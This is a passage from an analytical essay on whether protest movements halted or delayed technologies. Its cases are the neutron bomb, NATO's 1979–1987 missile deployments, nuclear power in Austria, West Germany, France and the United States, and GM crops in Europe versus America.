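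Six days later he signed the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 7* (1981). It authorized production, restricted storage to the United States and required a further presidential memorandum for any deployment. Censors removed the weapon's name from the version released in 2008. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2012) reports that Allen Thomson found the full title, "Enhanced Radiation Weapons," in an already declassified 1991 directive. On 10 August Weinberger announced that assembly had begun and that the finished warheads could go overseas within hours (Rogers, *The United States Announces Production of Neutron Bombs*, 2023).

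By 1986 the United States had built about 380 neutron warheads for the Lance missile and 325 neutron shells for the eight-inch howitzer, but none went to Europe. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons eliminated, because a surprise Soviet invasion was no longer a realistic threat. The Army retired the last neutron warheads in 1992.

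No ally took the weapon, and under Reagan's plan none had much reason to. A government that asked for it would have invited the political fight it had escaped in 1978, while the likely hosts were already asking their voters to accept cruise missiles. Many European advisers at NATO also thought the weapon offered only a small tactical advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US decision on neutron bomb sends tremors through allied capitals*. If warheads could arrive from American depots within hours, the allies had most of the military benefit at little political risk. Schmidt and NATO's secretary-general, Joseph Luns, endorsed Reagan's decision.

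Viola writes that the decision passed "with few ripples" and attributes this to the Iranian hostage crisis and the invasion of Afghanistan, which had made Americans more assertive. This explains the American reaction better than the European one. Officials in London and Brussels complained that Reagan had consulted nobody, and defense planners feared that anger about the neutron bomb would spill over into the missile debate. The bigger difference from 1978 was that Reagan needed nothing from the allies, so the Dutch no longer had a veto.

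The 1978 result is probably better described as a relocation than as a halt or a delay, since the warheads were stored in American depots instead of West German ones. Production was delayed by three years and four months at most, and by less in practice because some parts had already been made. The weapon was never deployed in Europe. This gave the Dutch and West German campaigners most of what they had wanted, but it was a defeat for anyone who wanted the weapon never to exist.

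The opposition of 1977–1978 is probably much of the reason the warheads stayed out of Europe. Reagan's diary records Haig's worry about Europe immediately before the decision not to deploy, although Reagan does not say that one led to the other. If it did, the memory of the earlier protests affected the decision before anyone had organized new ones. The end of the Cold War also helped, because no crisis ever came in which Washington might have flown the warheads over.

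### What NATO changed

In January 1979 Carter met the leaders of Britain, France and West Germany in Guadeloupe. According to his memoirs, he complained that no European leader had been willing to accept neutron weapons, cruise missiles or the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could reach Soviet territory from West Germany. Schmidt replied that he would take new missiles only if other European countries did too, which left the allies in essentially the same deadlock as in 1978.

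On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers made what became known as the double-track decision. They agreed to deploy 572 American missiles from 1983 (108 Pershing IIs and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles) while offering to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. The official communiqué, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers* (1979), committed every country in the alliance's integrated military structure to the program. France, which was outside that structure, did not attend.

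All the governments committed on the same day, rather than waiting for one another as they had in 1978. They did so four years before the first missile was due and before the protests had grown large. Backing out later would mean breaking a public promise, which is harder than declining a request. Countries without missiles also shared some of the support costs through NATO's common funds.

The 1978 package had already offered to give up the neutron warhead in return for the SS-20, but that would have traded a battlefield weapon for a missile that could hit Paris or London. The 1979 offer covered similar missiles on both sides and asked for equal ceilings. NATO also promised to withdraw 1,000 older warheads from Europe and to fit the 572 new ones within the lower total. Ministers could therefore tell their critics that a Soviet concession might keep the new missiles out, and that Europe would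 have fewer nuclear weapons even without one.

In *NATO Nuclear Forces*, a briefing for the United States Congress, Sloan (1983) thought that if the talks failed, the West's ability to deploy could depend on whether Europeans blamed Washington or Moscow. The offer gave governments a way to persuade Europeans that Moscow was to blame, but it also obliged the United States to negotiate in a way Europeans would find credible.

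Five countries agreed to take missiles:

| Host | Planned missiles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 Pershing II, 96 cruise | Pershings arrived from November 1983; all 108 were in place by the end of 1985 |
| United Kingdom | 160 cruise | Deployment began in November 1983 |
| Italy | 112 cruise | Deployment began by early 1984 |
| Belgium | 48 cruise | The government postponed its decision; deployment began in March 1985 |
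| Netherlands | 48 cruise | The government postponed its decision, agreed in November 1985 and never received any |

West Germany had again refused to host the missiles alone. It required a unanimous NATO decision and at least one other host on the European mainland that had no nuclear weapons of its own. Britain could not meet that condition, but Italy could, and the Italian government was much steadier than the Dutch or the Belgian one. The Italian Socialists supported the missiles from inside the governing coalition. The Communists opposed them but muted their opposition for a time because they wanted to look like trustworthy partners for a future government.

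Adding Italy as a third candidate made each refusal less damaging. If each country again had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands would accept would be 87.5%, and a Dutch refusal would lower it only to 75%. The true chance was higher, because Italy was more likely than not to agree. NATO had also scheduled the Dutch and Belgian missiles for later in the program, so the two most hesitant governments could postpone their decisions without delaying the other countries.

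The missiles also had better prospects than the neutron bomb for other reasons. Schmidt had publicly raised the problem of Soviet medium-range missiles himself in October 1977, so the leader of the most important host country was now a sponsor of the program. The Soviet Union was deploying about one SS-20 a week, which gave supporters a visible threat to point to. And after the embarrassment of 1978, a second retreat would have damaged the alliance much more than the first, so in that respect the opponents' success against the neutron bomb made their next campaign harder.

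### The protests and the vote

The protests were far larger than those of 1977–1978. About 250,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and about as many or more in London's Hyde Park that autumn. In the Netherlands, about 400,000 marched in Amsterdam in November 1981, eight times as many as had marched against the neutron bomb, and about 550,000 in The Hague in October 1983. By 1983 about five million people had signed the Krefeld Appeal, a petition asking the West German government to withdraw its support for the missiles. If the size of the protests had decided the outcome, these missiles should have been easier to stop than the neutron bomb.

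According to Sloan, the movement had grown because the United States failed to ratify the SALT II treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington pressed for more defense spending while European economies were stagnant. The neutron bomb affair had also led many Europeans to suspect that the United States was preparing to fight a nuclear war in Europe. In October 1981 Reagan seemed to confirm the suspicion when he said a limited nuclear war there was possible. His remarks were a trigger event, and people learned more from them about the president who would control the missiles than about the missiles themselves.

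The movement also had allies in major parties, but by late 1983 those parties were out of power. Schmidt's Social Democrats were badly divided over the missiles. His coalition collapsed in the autumn of 1982, mainly over economic policy, when the Free Democrats left to govern with Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats. Kohl's coalition won a clear majority in the March 1983 election, though the anti-missile Greens entered parliament for the first time. In Britain, Labour opposed the missiles and lost the June 1983 election heavily.

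Once in opposition, the West German Social Democrats turned overwhelmingly against deployment, despite Schmidt's appeals. On 22 November 1983 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, voted 286 to 226 for deployment. The first Pershing II missiles arrived the next day, and the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in Geneva.

Despite the vote, the movement may have had a chance in West Germany. If the Social Democrats had still been in government in November 1983, Schmidt would have had to carry out the decision against most of his own party, and he might have failed or resigned. Voters and politicians changed the government largely for other reasons, but the change removed that danger. Elites were more divided in 1983 than in 1978, but the government whose consent NATO needed no longer was.

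The protests did set some limits. Sloan judged in January 1983 that neither Bonn nor London could accept more missiles than already planned. So if the Dutch and Belgians refused their 96, NATO would probably have had to do without them. The protesters had some influence over the size of the program, about a sixth of which was in doubt, but not enough to stop it.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch government agreed to the 1979 decision but made its own participation depend on the ratification of SALT II and the outcome of the missile talks. Within weeks, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to suspend work on the treaty, and the talks did not begin in earnest until late 1981. Successive Dutch cabinets put off deciding whether to accept the missiles. Sloan called the Netherlands the "weakest link" in the plan, and the historian Walter Laqueur coined the word "Hollanditis"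 for the pacifist mood he feared would spread from there to the rest of Europe.

In June 1984 Ruud Lubbers's center-right cabinet made Dutch deployment depend on the number of Soviet SS-20s. The Netherlands would take its 48 cruise missiles in 1988 if that number rose above the current 378 by 1 November 1985, and none otherwise. This delayed the planned deployment by about two years and let the cabinet say that the decision was up to Moscow. By November 1985 NATO counted 441 SS-20s, and the cabinet agreed to deployment. Opponents had collected 3.75 million signatures, equal to about a quarter of the population and three times as many as the campaign against the neutron bomb, but they did not change the decision.

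On 8 December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all land-based missiles of this class on both sides. No cruise missile had reached the Dutch base at Woensdrecht. Of the six outcomes, the Dutch case fits delay until other events settled the matter.

Belgium, like the Netherlands, had a hesitant coalition, strong opposition and a promise of 48 missiles, and it also postponed. In 1981 NATO sources expected the Dutch attitude to sway the Flemish parties in Belgium. Yet the Belgian government accepted its first missiles in March 1985, while the Dutch were still waiting for their deadline. The extra Dutch delay lasted just long enough for the treaty to come before deployment, which nobody in The Hague could have known in 1984. Without the protests, the Netherlands would very probably have had missiles by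 1987. The protests therefore had a large effect at Woensdrecht, but Woensdrecht accounted for only 8% of the NATO program.

### Did protest help bring about the INF Treaty?

The treaty gave the European movement what it had marched for, four years after the movement had failed to stop the deployment of the missiles. Historians disagree about whether the marches contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, believes that both the marches and the American campaign for a nuclear freeze did. Jeffrey Herf, a historian of the missile dispute in West Germany, gives more weight to NATO's resolve in deploying the missiles, which he believes helped bring about Gorbachev's reforms.

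The best evidence that the protests had an effect is the change in the American offer. In 1979 NATO had proposed equal ceilings, which would have left both sides with some missiles. On 18 November 1981, five weeks after the Bonn demonstration, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and the older SS-4 and SS-5 missiles. Sloan wrote that the proposal responded to some of the protesters' concerns. The 1987 treaty followed the same principle.

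European pressure also seems to have affected the timing of the talks. The Reagan administration took office intending to give arms control a lower priority. But by 1 May 1981 it had issued a directive, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, to begin missile negotiations by the end of the year. Haig announced the decision at a NATO meeting a few days later, after what Sloan described as "bloody infighting" in Washington. The largest demonstrations came later, but the movement already had significant support in several countries, and the host governments needed talks to contain it.

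The other side can point out that Moscow rejected the zero option while NATO had no such missiles in Europe and accepted the principle only after NATO had installed several hundred. The Pershing II gave Moscow a particular reason to bargain, because Soviet commentators feared a missile that could hit Soviet targets in less than five minutes. Just before the deployment in 1983, the Soviet Union had offered to remove 572 warheads if NATO cancelled its plans. That was more than half of the roughly 1,020 warheads on the SS-20s that Sloan had counted in January, so a successful protest movement might still have won Europe some reductions, though far fewer than the zero option required.

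The order of events cannot settle the question, because the Soviet Union also had a new leader after March 1985. Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. His testimony is important, but he had an interest in appearing responsive to Western public opinion. He also had economic reasons to want a cheaper arms race.

The Nuclear Freeze campaign has a weaker claim to credit for the treaty than the European movement does. Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, launched it in 1980 with a proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze referendum approved it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but the Republican majority in the Senate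 blocked it. Reagan won a landslide in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

Most of this came after the zero option, so it cannot explain the offer. Sloan noted that the missiles had faced relatively little American political opposition before 1982. The freeze proposal would also have had a different result from the treaty. In January 1983 it would have left NATO with no new missiles and the Soviet Union with about 340 SS-20s. Polls found that most Americans supported a freeze but did not want one that preserved a Soviet advantage.

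The campaign may have influenced Reagan's tone and political calculations. In April 1982, a month after senators introduced the freeze resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, recalled that the White House saw the movement as a threat to its support in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election. But Reagan himself feared nuclear war, and he had already offered to abolish the missiles. The campaign probably made it easier for him to sign a treaty in 1987 and harder to abandon arms control before then. The European movement contributed more, by helping to bring about the offer to abolish the missiles.

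## Nuclear power: one technology, different outcomes in different countries

Nuclear power is a better test of how different political systems respond to the same kind of protest than the missile disputes, which took place inside one alliance. In the 1970s most rich democracies were building similar reactors, and opponents used similar tactics, including site occupations, lawsuits, marches and petitions. Yet by the mid-1980s France had carried out its program almost as planned, Austria had finished a plant but never switched it on, and American utilities had cancelled about a hundred reactor orders.

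### Open states and strong states

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Herbert Kitschelt traced these differences to how open a state is to new demands and how able it is to carry out its policies. According to Honda's *Political Process Approach* (1997), Kitschelt considered a state more open if it has many parties, a legislature independent of the executive, interest groups that compete freely for influence, and ways of building new demands into a winning coalition. He considered it better able to carry out its policies if its administration is centralized, the government has firm control over the economy, and the courts depend on the executive.

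Kitschelt expected movements in open states to work through parties, hearings and courts, and movements in closed states to turn to confrontation. He expected large changes in policy only in Sweden, where a movement could win a decision and the state could then carry it out. He also calculated how late the reactors were, on average:

| Country | Type of state | What Kitschelt expected | Delay, early 1980s | Delay by 1984 |
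|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open, strong | Access and large policy changes | 17 months | 26 months |
| United States | Open, weak | Access but few policy changes | 74 months | 86 months |
| France | Closed, strong | Confrontation, with little access or policy change | 16 months | 16 months |
| West Germany | Closed, weak | Confrontation, with little access or policy change | 42 months | 56 months |

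France fits the scheme well. It had no atomic energy law, and its courts could review little more than whether officials had followed procedure. According to Kolb, opponents sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost nearly every case. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the site of a new type of reactor at Creys-Malville. The march ended in a violent clash with police, and the movement never fully recovered.

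Sweden is a weaker example of public backlash stopping nuclear power now than it was in 1986. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. But it let the utilities finish the twelve reactors they had planned, and six of those were still running in 2025.

The governments of the United States and West Germany went on supporting nuclear power, but their plants ran years late. Kitschelt, in *Institucionalni pogoji za inovacije na področju energetske politike*, a translated chapter from his 1983 book on energy policy, attributed the delays to groups that lose when a government makes a decision and try again when officials carry it out. These groups are more likely to succeed where federalism and independent agencies divide up the administration, because an opponent in any one part of it can hold up the work.

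Other scholars have found the scheme too rigid. Institutions change slowly, so they cannot explain why a movement grows, shrinks or changes tactics within a few years. Honda adds that institutions seem better at explaining how movements behave than what governments finally do. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), a comparison of the United States, France and West Germany, also calls the concept too simplistic.

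Political openness is also hard to measure. Kitschelt classified West Germany as closed and Sweden as open, while Kolb counts West Germany among the most open countries and Sweden among the relatively closed ones. Much of the disagreement is about federalism and the courts, which Kitschelt treated as weaknesses in carrying out policy and Kolb treats as ways into the political process. They agree on the more useful point that West German opponents could turn to courts and state governments and French opponents could not.

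### Zwentendorf: fewer than 30,000 votes

Work on Austria's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, began in 1972, and the utilities planned two more. Protests grew from 1974. Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor and a strong supporter of the plant, tried to persuade some conservative members of parliament to vote for starting it up. When he failed, he called a referendum in 1978, although his party had a majority. He seems to have wanted others to share the responsibility, much as Carter had with the neutron bomb earlier that year.

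The conservative People's Party had backed nuclear power when it was in office but turned anti-nuclear "overnight," according to the House of Austrian History's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*. Kreisky then hinted that he might resign if he lost the referendum, which gave conservatives who liked nuclear power but disliked him a reason to vote no.

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against starting the plant by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, according to *The Year 1978*, a page on the Zwentendorf plant's website. If 14,735 of the 3.2 million voters had switched from no to yes, the plant would have opened. With so small a margin, several things were each enough to decide the result, including the protest campaign, the conservatives' change of position and Kreisky's hint. Kolb considers the outcome something of an accident, and thinks it extremely likely that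 the movement would have lost if most conservative leaders had not argued for a no vote. But without the protests, those leaders would have had no controversy to exploit.

The result lasted because parliament quickly made it hard to undo. In December 1978 it voted without dissent to ban nuclear power, and repeal would have needed a two-thirds majority and another referendum. Kreisky and his successor still looked for a way to open the plant. Their last attempt failed in 1985, and the owners agreed to liquidate the company that March. The Chernobyl accident, which the House of Austrian History credits with ending these plans, happened in April 1986, a year after the owners had given up. Zwentendorf's *After the Referendum* puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

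### Wyhl: an occupation and a court

Wyhl is a village of about 3,000 people on the Rhine in southwestern Germany. The regional utility, Badenwerk, planned four reactors there totaling 5,200 megawatts. Mossmann (1975), in *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl*, wrote that it would be the largest nuclear station in the world. Most of those who voted in a village referendum agreed to sell the land. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, opponents called the vote unfair because residents had received letters threatening expropriation if they refused.

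On 18 February 1975 about 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site and stopped the machines. The police removed them within days. A crowd of 20,000 to 30,000 then gathered, and protesters retook the site and held it for about ten months.

In March a court in Freiburg ordered the work to stop. A lawsuit against a construction permit normally suspended building, but the licensing authority had used an emergency power to let it continue. The authority argued that the region would otherwise run short of electricity, but the judges were not convinced. The utility, the state government and the protesters later informally agreed to a moratorium.

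A higher court approved the plant in 1982, but by then the forecasts had changed. The state government announced in 1983 that the region would not need the plant for another decade, and Badenwerk never built it. The opponents lost the case, but it had delayed construction long enough to stop the plant. Kolb notes that West German utilities eventually finished almost all the projects they had begun before the protests of 1975–1977, so without the occupation, Badenwerk would probably have finished Wyhl too.

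People came to Wyhl from across Western Europe to learn how to do the same at home, but most of them failed. Stephen Milder, writing on the Environment & Society Portal, stresses that the occupation followed four years of smaller protests in which French and German villagers, winegrowers and scientists from Freiburg learned to work together. The police had also learned from Wyhl. At Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany, attempted occupations turned into battles with the police, and both plants opened in the 1980s.

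The violence at Brokdorf in late 1976 made nuclear power a national issue and divided West Germany's two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats. Courts had ruled unanimously against opponents of nuclear power while politicians agreed about it, but became less predictable once the politicians disagreed. The Brokdorf judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians had not settled it. In 1977 courts suspended work on four plants. The government also made new licences depend on a practical plan for nuclear waste. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982, a de facto moratorium, although the government still officially wanted more reactors.

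### Shoreham: finished, licensed and abandoned

In 1965, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed a nuclear plant at an estimated cost of $65–75 million. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996), the estimate rose to $217 million in 1969, for a larger plant at Shoreham, and to $560 million in 1973, when construction began. The final cost was $5.6 billion. LILCO blamed federal safety rules for most of the increase, but state regulators attributed $1.4 billion of it to the company's mistakes.

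In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring workable evacuation plans, which depended on local officials. This gave Suffolk County a way to block the Shoreham plant, which stood there. In 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be safely evacuated, according to Newsday's *Don't make nuclear part of NY standard*, and the county withdrew from planning. Local opponents did not have this power when LILCO started building the plant, and they gained it just as the company was finishing.

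LILCO went ahead with tests at up to 5% of full power in 1985, which made the plant radioactive and more expensive to dismantle. In October 1987 the NRC dropped the rule that required local participation (*N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, Los Angeles Times, May 1988). That removed the county's veto, so the state stepped up its own efforts to close the plant. The state had leverage because one of its commissions set LILCO's electricity rates, and the company badly needed an increase.

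Governor Mario Cuomo and LILCO reached a first agreement in May 1988 and a final one in 1989. LILCO promised never to run Shoreham, and in return it got a rate increase, help in regaining a sound credit rating, and an end to some of the lawsuits against it. In April 1989, with the agreement already in place, the NRC granted the plant a full operating licence. Shareholders had to absorb the $1.4 billion, and customers had to pay the other $4.2 billion over forty years. In 1994 the average household paid an extra $424 for electricity because of Shoreham.

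Most of the cost overruns at LILCO's plant came before the county's vote and had little to do with public opposition. But once LILCO had spent the money and obtained a licence, only the political conflict kept the plant from running. The company agreed to give up the plant because its customers were paying most of the cost of abandoning it.

### How delay raises the cost

Lawsuits rarely stopped a reactor outright. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a nuclear licence. But a power company borrows to build a plant that earns nothing until it runs, so a delay caused by a lawsuit costs the company money even if it wins.

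Suppose that a company spends $200 million at the end of each of five years and pays 10% interest. By the end of the fifth year it owes $1.22 billion. Opponents then hold up the operating licence for three years:

debt after the delay = $1.22 billion × 1.10³ ≈ $1.63 billion

The delay adds about $400 million to the total cost without improving the plant. Interest now makes up 38% of that total, close to the 36% for carrying costs at Shoreham. At 5% interest, the same delay would add only about $175 million. If opponents had won the three-year delay before construction began, the company would have had no debt on which to pay interest. Protest late in a project therefore costs the sponsor more, although by then the sponsor also has more reason to finish.

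On Kitschelt's figures, a 10% rate would add about 80% to the cost of the average late American plant and 13% to that of a French one if all the delay came when a plant was nearly complete. The real effect was smaller because much of the delay came earlier.

Kolb writes that litigation also slowed construction because West German officials spent longer on each permit to make it "court-proof." Stricter safety requirements during the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the design work. He cites a 1981 estimate that nuclear electricity in West Germany would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, not 14.7, without court-ordered delays and changes in safety rules. Delay and regulation together could explain at most that difference, and some of the new rules would have come anyway as engineers learned more about accidents.

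Delays also had causes unrelated to protest. Shoreham's backup diesel generators failed in a 1983 test, and some American utilities slowed construction because they were short of money or customers. Kitschelt's averages include these delays, so they do not measure the effect of the movements alone.

### Did economics stop American reactors?

The main rival explanation is that nuclear power failed in the United States because it was a bad investment. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 4 in 1975 and none for roughly thirty years after 1978. The Three Mile Island accident, which people often blame for the collapse, happened in March 1979, after the orders had stopped. The anti-nuclear movement's best-known site occupation, at Seabrook, New Hampshire, was in 1977, also too late to explain the fall in orders.

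Slower growth in demand is a much better explanation. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and about 3% a year for the rest of the decade. At that slower rate, a utility that expected its sales to double in ten years would have seen them rise by only a third. High interest rates also made unfinished plants more expensive to finance, and many utilities cancelled reactors they no longer needed.

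Economics alone does not explain the differences between countries, since the oil crisis affected all of them. France responded in 1974 by speeding up its nuclear program. *Government Credible Commitment to the Nuclear Power Industry* (2001) examines why the American industry declined when Japan, Sweden, France, Britain and Germany faced similar opposition but kept promoting nuclear power. It looks for an explanation in whether a government can make a believable promise to an industry, which depends on both public opinion and how the government is organized. A state-owned French utility could expect the rules to stay much the same during construction, while the American utility LILCO could not.

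Another economic argument is that France had to protect its nuclear industry because it had no strong domestic energy companies, while the United States could let its nuclear industry struggle. Kitschelt replied that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries and still retreated from nuclear power.

The economic and political explanations also overlap. Kolb accepts that American utilities abandoned plants mainly for financial reasons, but argues that politics helped create the financial problem. This is true of construction costs and interest, but less so of demand, which anti-nuclear groups could do little to change. The movement probably had little influence on the fall in orders after 1973. It had more influence on how many unfinished plants survived, and the most at a few sites such as Shoreham.

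US orders for new plants had already ended by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The accident mainly affected plants under construction, which faced stricter rules and longer delays. In Spain, the Socialists took a firm position against nuclear power only after the accident. They won office in 1982 and then declared a moratorium, which halted five plants under construction.

### Germany after Fukushima

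On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Within days Angela Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes that her government had granted the year before, and ordered Germany's oldest reactors off the grid. On 26 March more than 200,000 people demonstrated in German cities. The next day the Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, after 58 years in power. The state soon had Germany's first Green premier. In June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by the end of 2022.

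France kept its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, while Germany decided to phase its reactors out. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power*, which examines Sweden, France and West Germany after the 1973 oil shock, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, starts from the idea that a shock may push an issue up the agenda, but that public opinion and approaching elections affect what happens next. When the Fukushima accident happened, Germany had an anti-nuclear movement more than 35 years old, a Green party that had grown partly out of it, and a phase-out law that Merkel had reversed only months earlier. The accident explains why Germany made its decision in 2011, but it decided against nuclear power in large part because of the earlier protests.

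The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate the cost of Germany's nuclear closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year in 2019, and at €3–8 billion a year in the version published in 2022. Most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, which they first estimated at about 1,100 a year. The range is wide because the result depends on how one values a life and on what Germany would otherwise have burned. They concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk of a nuclear accident considerably for the benefits of the closures to exceed the costs.

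These costs created little pressure to reverse the policy, perhaps because nobody can tell which deaths the extra coal caused. The government paid the plants' owners about €2.4 billion in compensation, which ended their lawsuits. Even when Russia cut gas supplies in 2022 and electricity prices rose sharply, the government extended the operation of the last three reactors by only three and a half months, to April 2023.

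### How long a halt lasts

Several governments have recently become more open to nuclear power. In May 2025 the Belgian parliament repealed a 2003 law that required the country's reactors to close and banned new ones. In August 2025 the Swiss government asked parliament to lift a ban on new plants that voters had approved in 2017. Denmark began to study small reactors in 2025, forty years after its parliament had ruled out nuclear power. In Japan, where every reactor had stopped by September 2013, operators had restarted 14 by the end of 2025. In early 2026 the company that had run Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident.

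A legal ban can last about as long as the majority behind it. In Germany, one coalition passed a nuclear phase-out in 2002, and another weakened it eight years later. The 2011 phase-out law had support from nearly every party and was still in force when the last reactor closed. Austria's ban passed unanimously in 1978 and is still in force.

A closed plant can reopen only if it is still intact. Japan could restart reactors because their owners had kept them in working order. Cuomo wanted Shoreham destroyed, telling reporters that this would prevent any chance of its resurrection (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Friedrich Merz, a critic of the German phase-out, became chancellor in 2025, but his coalition took office with no plan to restart the closed plants, which their owners were already dismantling.

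Decision-making rules can also keep a halt in place after opinion has changed. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about 4.3 million people voted to restart it if regulators found it safe, and 1.5 million voted against. The proposal failed because the law required yes votes from a quarter of eligible voters, or about 5 million.

Lifting a ban on nuclear power does not by itself restore the lost electricity. Belgium closed two more reactors in the months after its parliament voted for repeal, which left it with two of its original seven. A country that wants new plants has to find a site, a builder and trained staff, and then wait a decade or more, so a twenty-year ban can keep new plants from operating for more than thirty years.

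## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Opponents of nuclear power worked mainly through governments and courts, while opponents of GM crops also pressured the companies that buy farmers' crops. This helps explain why opponents of GM crops were much more successful in Europe than in the United States. Breeders make a GM crop by inserting genes, often from another species, into a plant's DNA. The most common changes let the plant survive a weedkiller or make its own insecticide.

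The same firms offered the same seeds on both continents. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018), a Sentience Institute case study, reports that farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999, one of the fastest starts of any technology. By 2016 the total was about 185 million hectares, with about 72 million (39%) in the United States. Europe had roughly 100,000 hectares of a single insect-resistant maize, grown mainly in Spain.

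### Europe, 1996–1999

In the 1980s Europe had no significant common rules on GM crops. The rules it adopted in 1990 covered every plant made by genetic engineering, whatever the change did to the plant, while American regulators looked mainly at the finished product. Every GM seed in Europe therefore needed special approval, and any member state could object.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. That year Monsanto's soybeans, engineered to tolerate its weedkiller Roundup, began arriving in Europe unlabeled and mixed with ordinary soybeans. Many people felt tricked. A Monsanto employee, quoted in The Conversation's *GM foods*, explained why the company had not expected this reaction: "It never occurred to us that anybody would be interested in plant breeding." In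 February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, and press coverage of genetic engineering grew again.

Opposition rose in nearly every country, but very unevenly. Mohorčich reproduces these results from the EU's Eurobarometer surveys:

| Country | Opposed GM food in 1996 | Opposed GM food in 1999 | Joined the 1999 block on approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | Yes |
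| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | Yes |
| France | 46% | 65% | Yes |
| Denmark | 57% | 65% | Yes |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | No |
| Sweden | 58% | 59% | No |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | No |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | No |

In 1997, several governments began banning crops that the EU had already approved, using a safeguard clause meant for new evidence of risk. Austria, Luxembourg, France, Italy, Greece and Germany eventually imposed nine such bans.

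Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also tried to influence the approval process by finding national regulators who were already wary and giving them scientific papers and experts who could raise objections. One activist recalled that the companies' applications were "really quite sketchy" and easy to criticize. Requests for more data accumulated, and each took time. The EU approved its last GM crop of the decade in October 1998.

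In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. They held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national ministers decide, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. The European Commission, which ran the approval process, did not try to force the applications through, and the result was the de facto moratorium. According to a summary by InforMEA, a database on environmental treaties, a later trade ruling found that the five governments, the Commission or both had prevented approvals by what they did or failed to do.

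France had supported the technology as recently as 1997. The British government also backed away from its earlier support. Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* notes that protest in Britain peaked in 1999 and then declined as the government retreated from commercial planting.

### The supermarkets

In *Targeting capital* (2009), the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro asked why the British movement effectively closed the market for GM food while a similar American movement had almost no effect. They looked for the answer in the supply chain. Seed firms sell to farmers, who sell to grain handlers and food processors, who sell to retailers. Each depends on its buyers, so if retailers refuse a product, the effect can reach back to the seed firm.

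Britain had a few large supermarket chains, which competed fiercely, partly on the quality of their food. They sold much of it under their own names, so a complaint about an ingredient was also a complaint about the supermarket. In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Schurman and Munro describe the supermarkets as both "very powerful and very vulnerable." The chains could also drop genetically modified ingredients cheaply, because European processors had other suppliers who sold unmodified ones.

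In March 1998 the supermarket chain Iceland said it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. By the spring of 1999 nearly all the major European supermarkets and food manufacturers had followed. Some farmers outside the EU then stopped planting GM crops because they feared European buyers would refuse them.

American retailers were harder to persuade than British ones. *Reading Summaries (9): Anti-Genetic Engineering Movement in the U.S. and Britain* (2017), a blog summary of the 2009 article, gives the four largest chains 27% of grocery sales in the United States and over 70% in Britain. Winning over four companies would therefore have changed most of the British market but only about a quarter of the American one. The summary also contrasts 24,600 American stores with 6,500 British ones, but this matters less because the United States had more than four times as many people.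 American supermarkets also tended to side with the biotechnology industry and helped it fight campaigns for labels.

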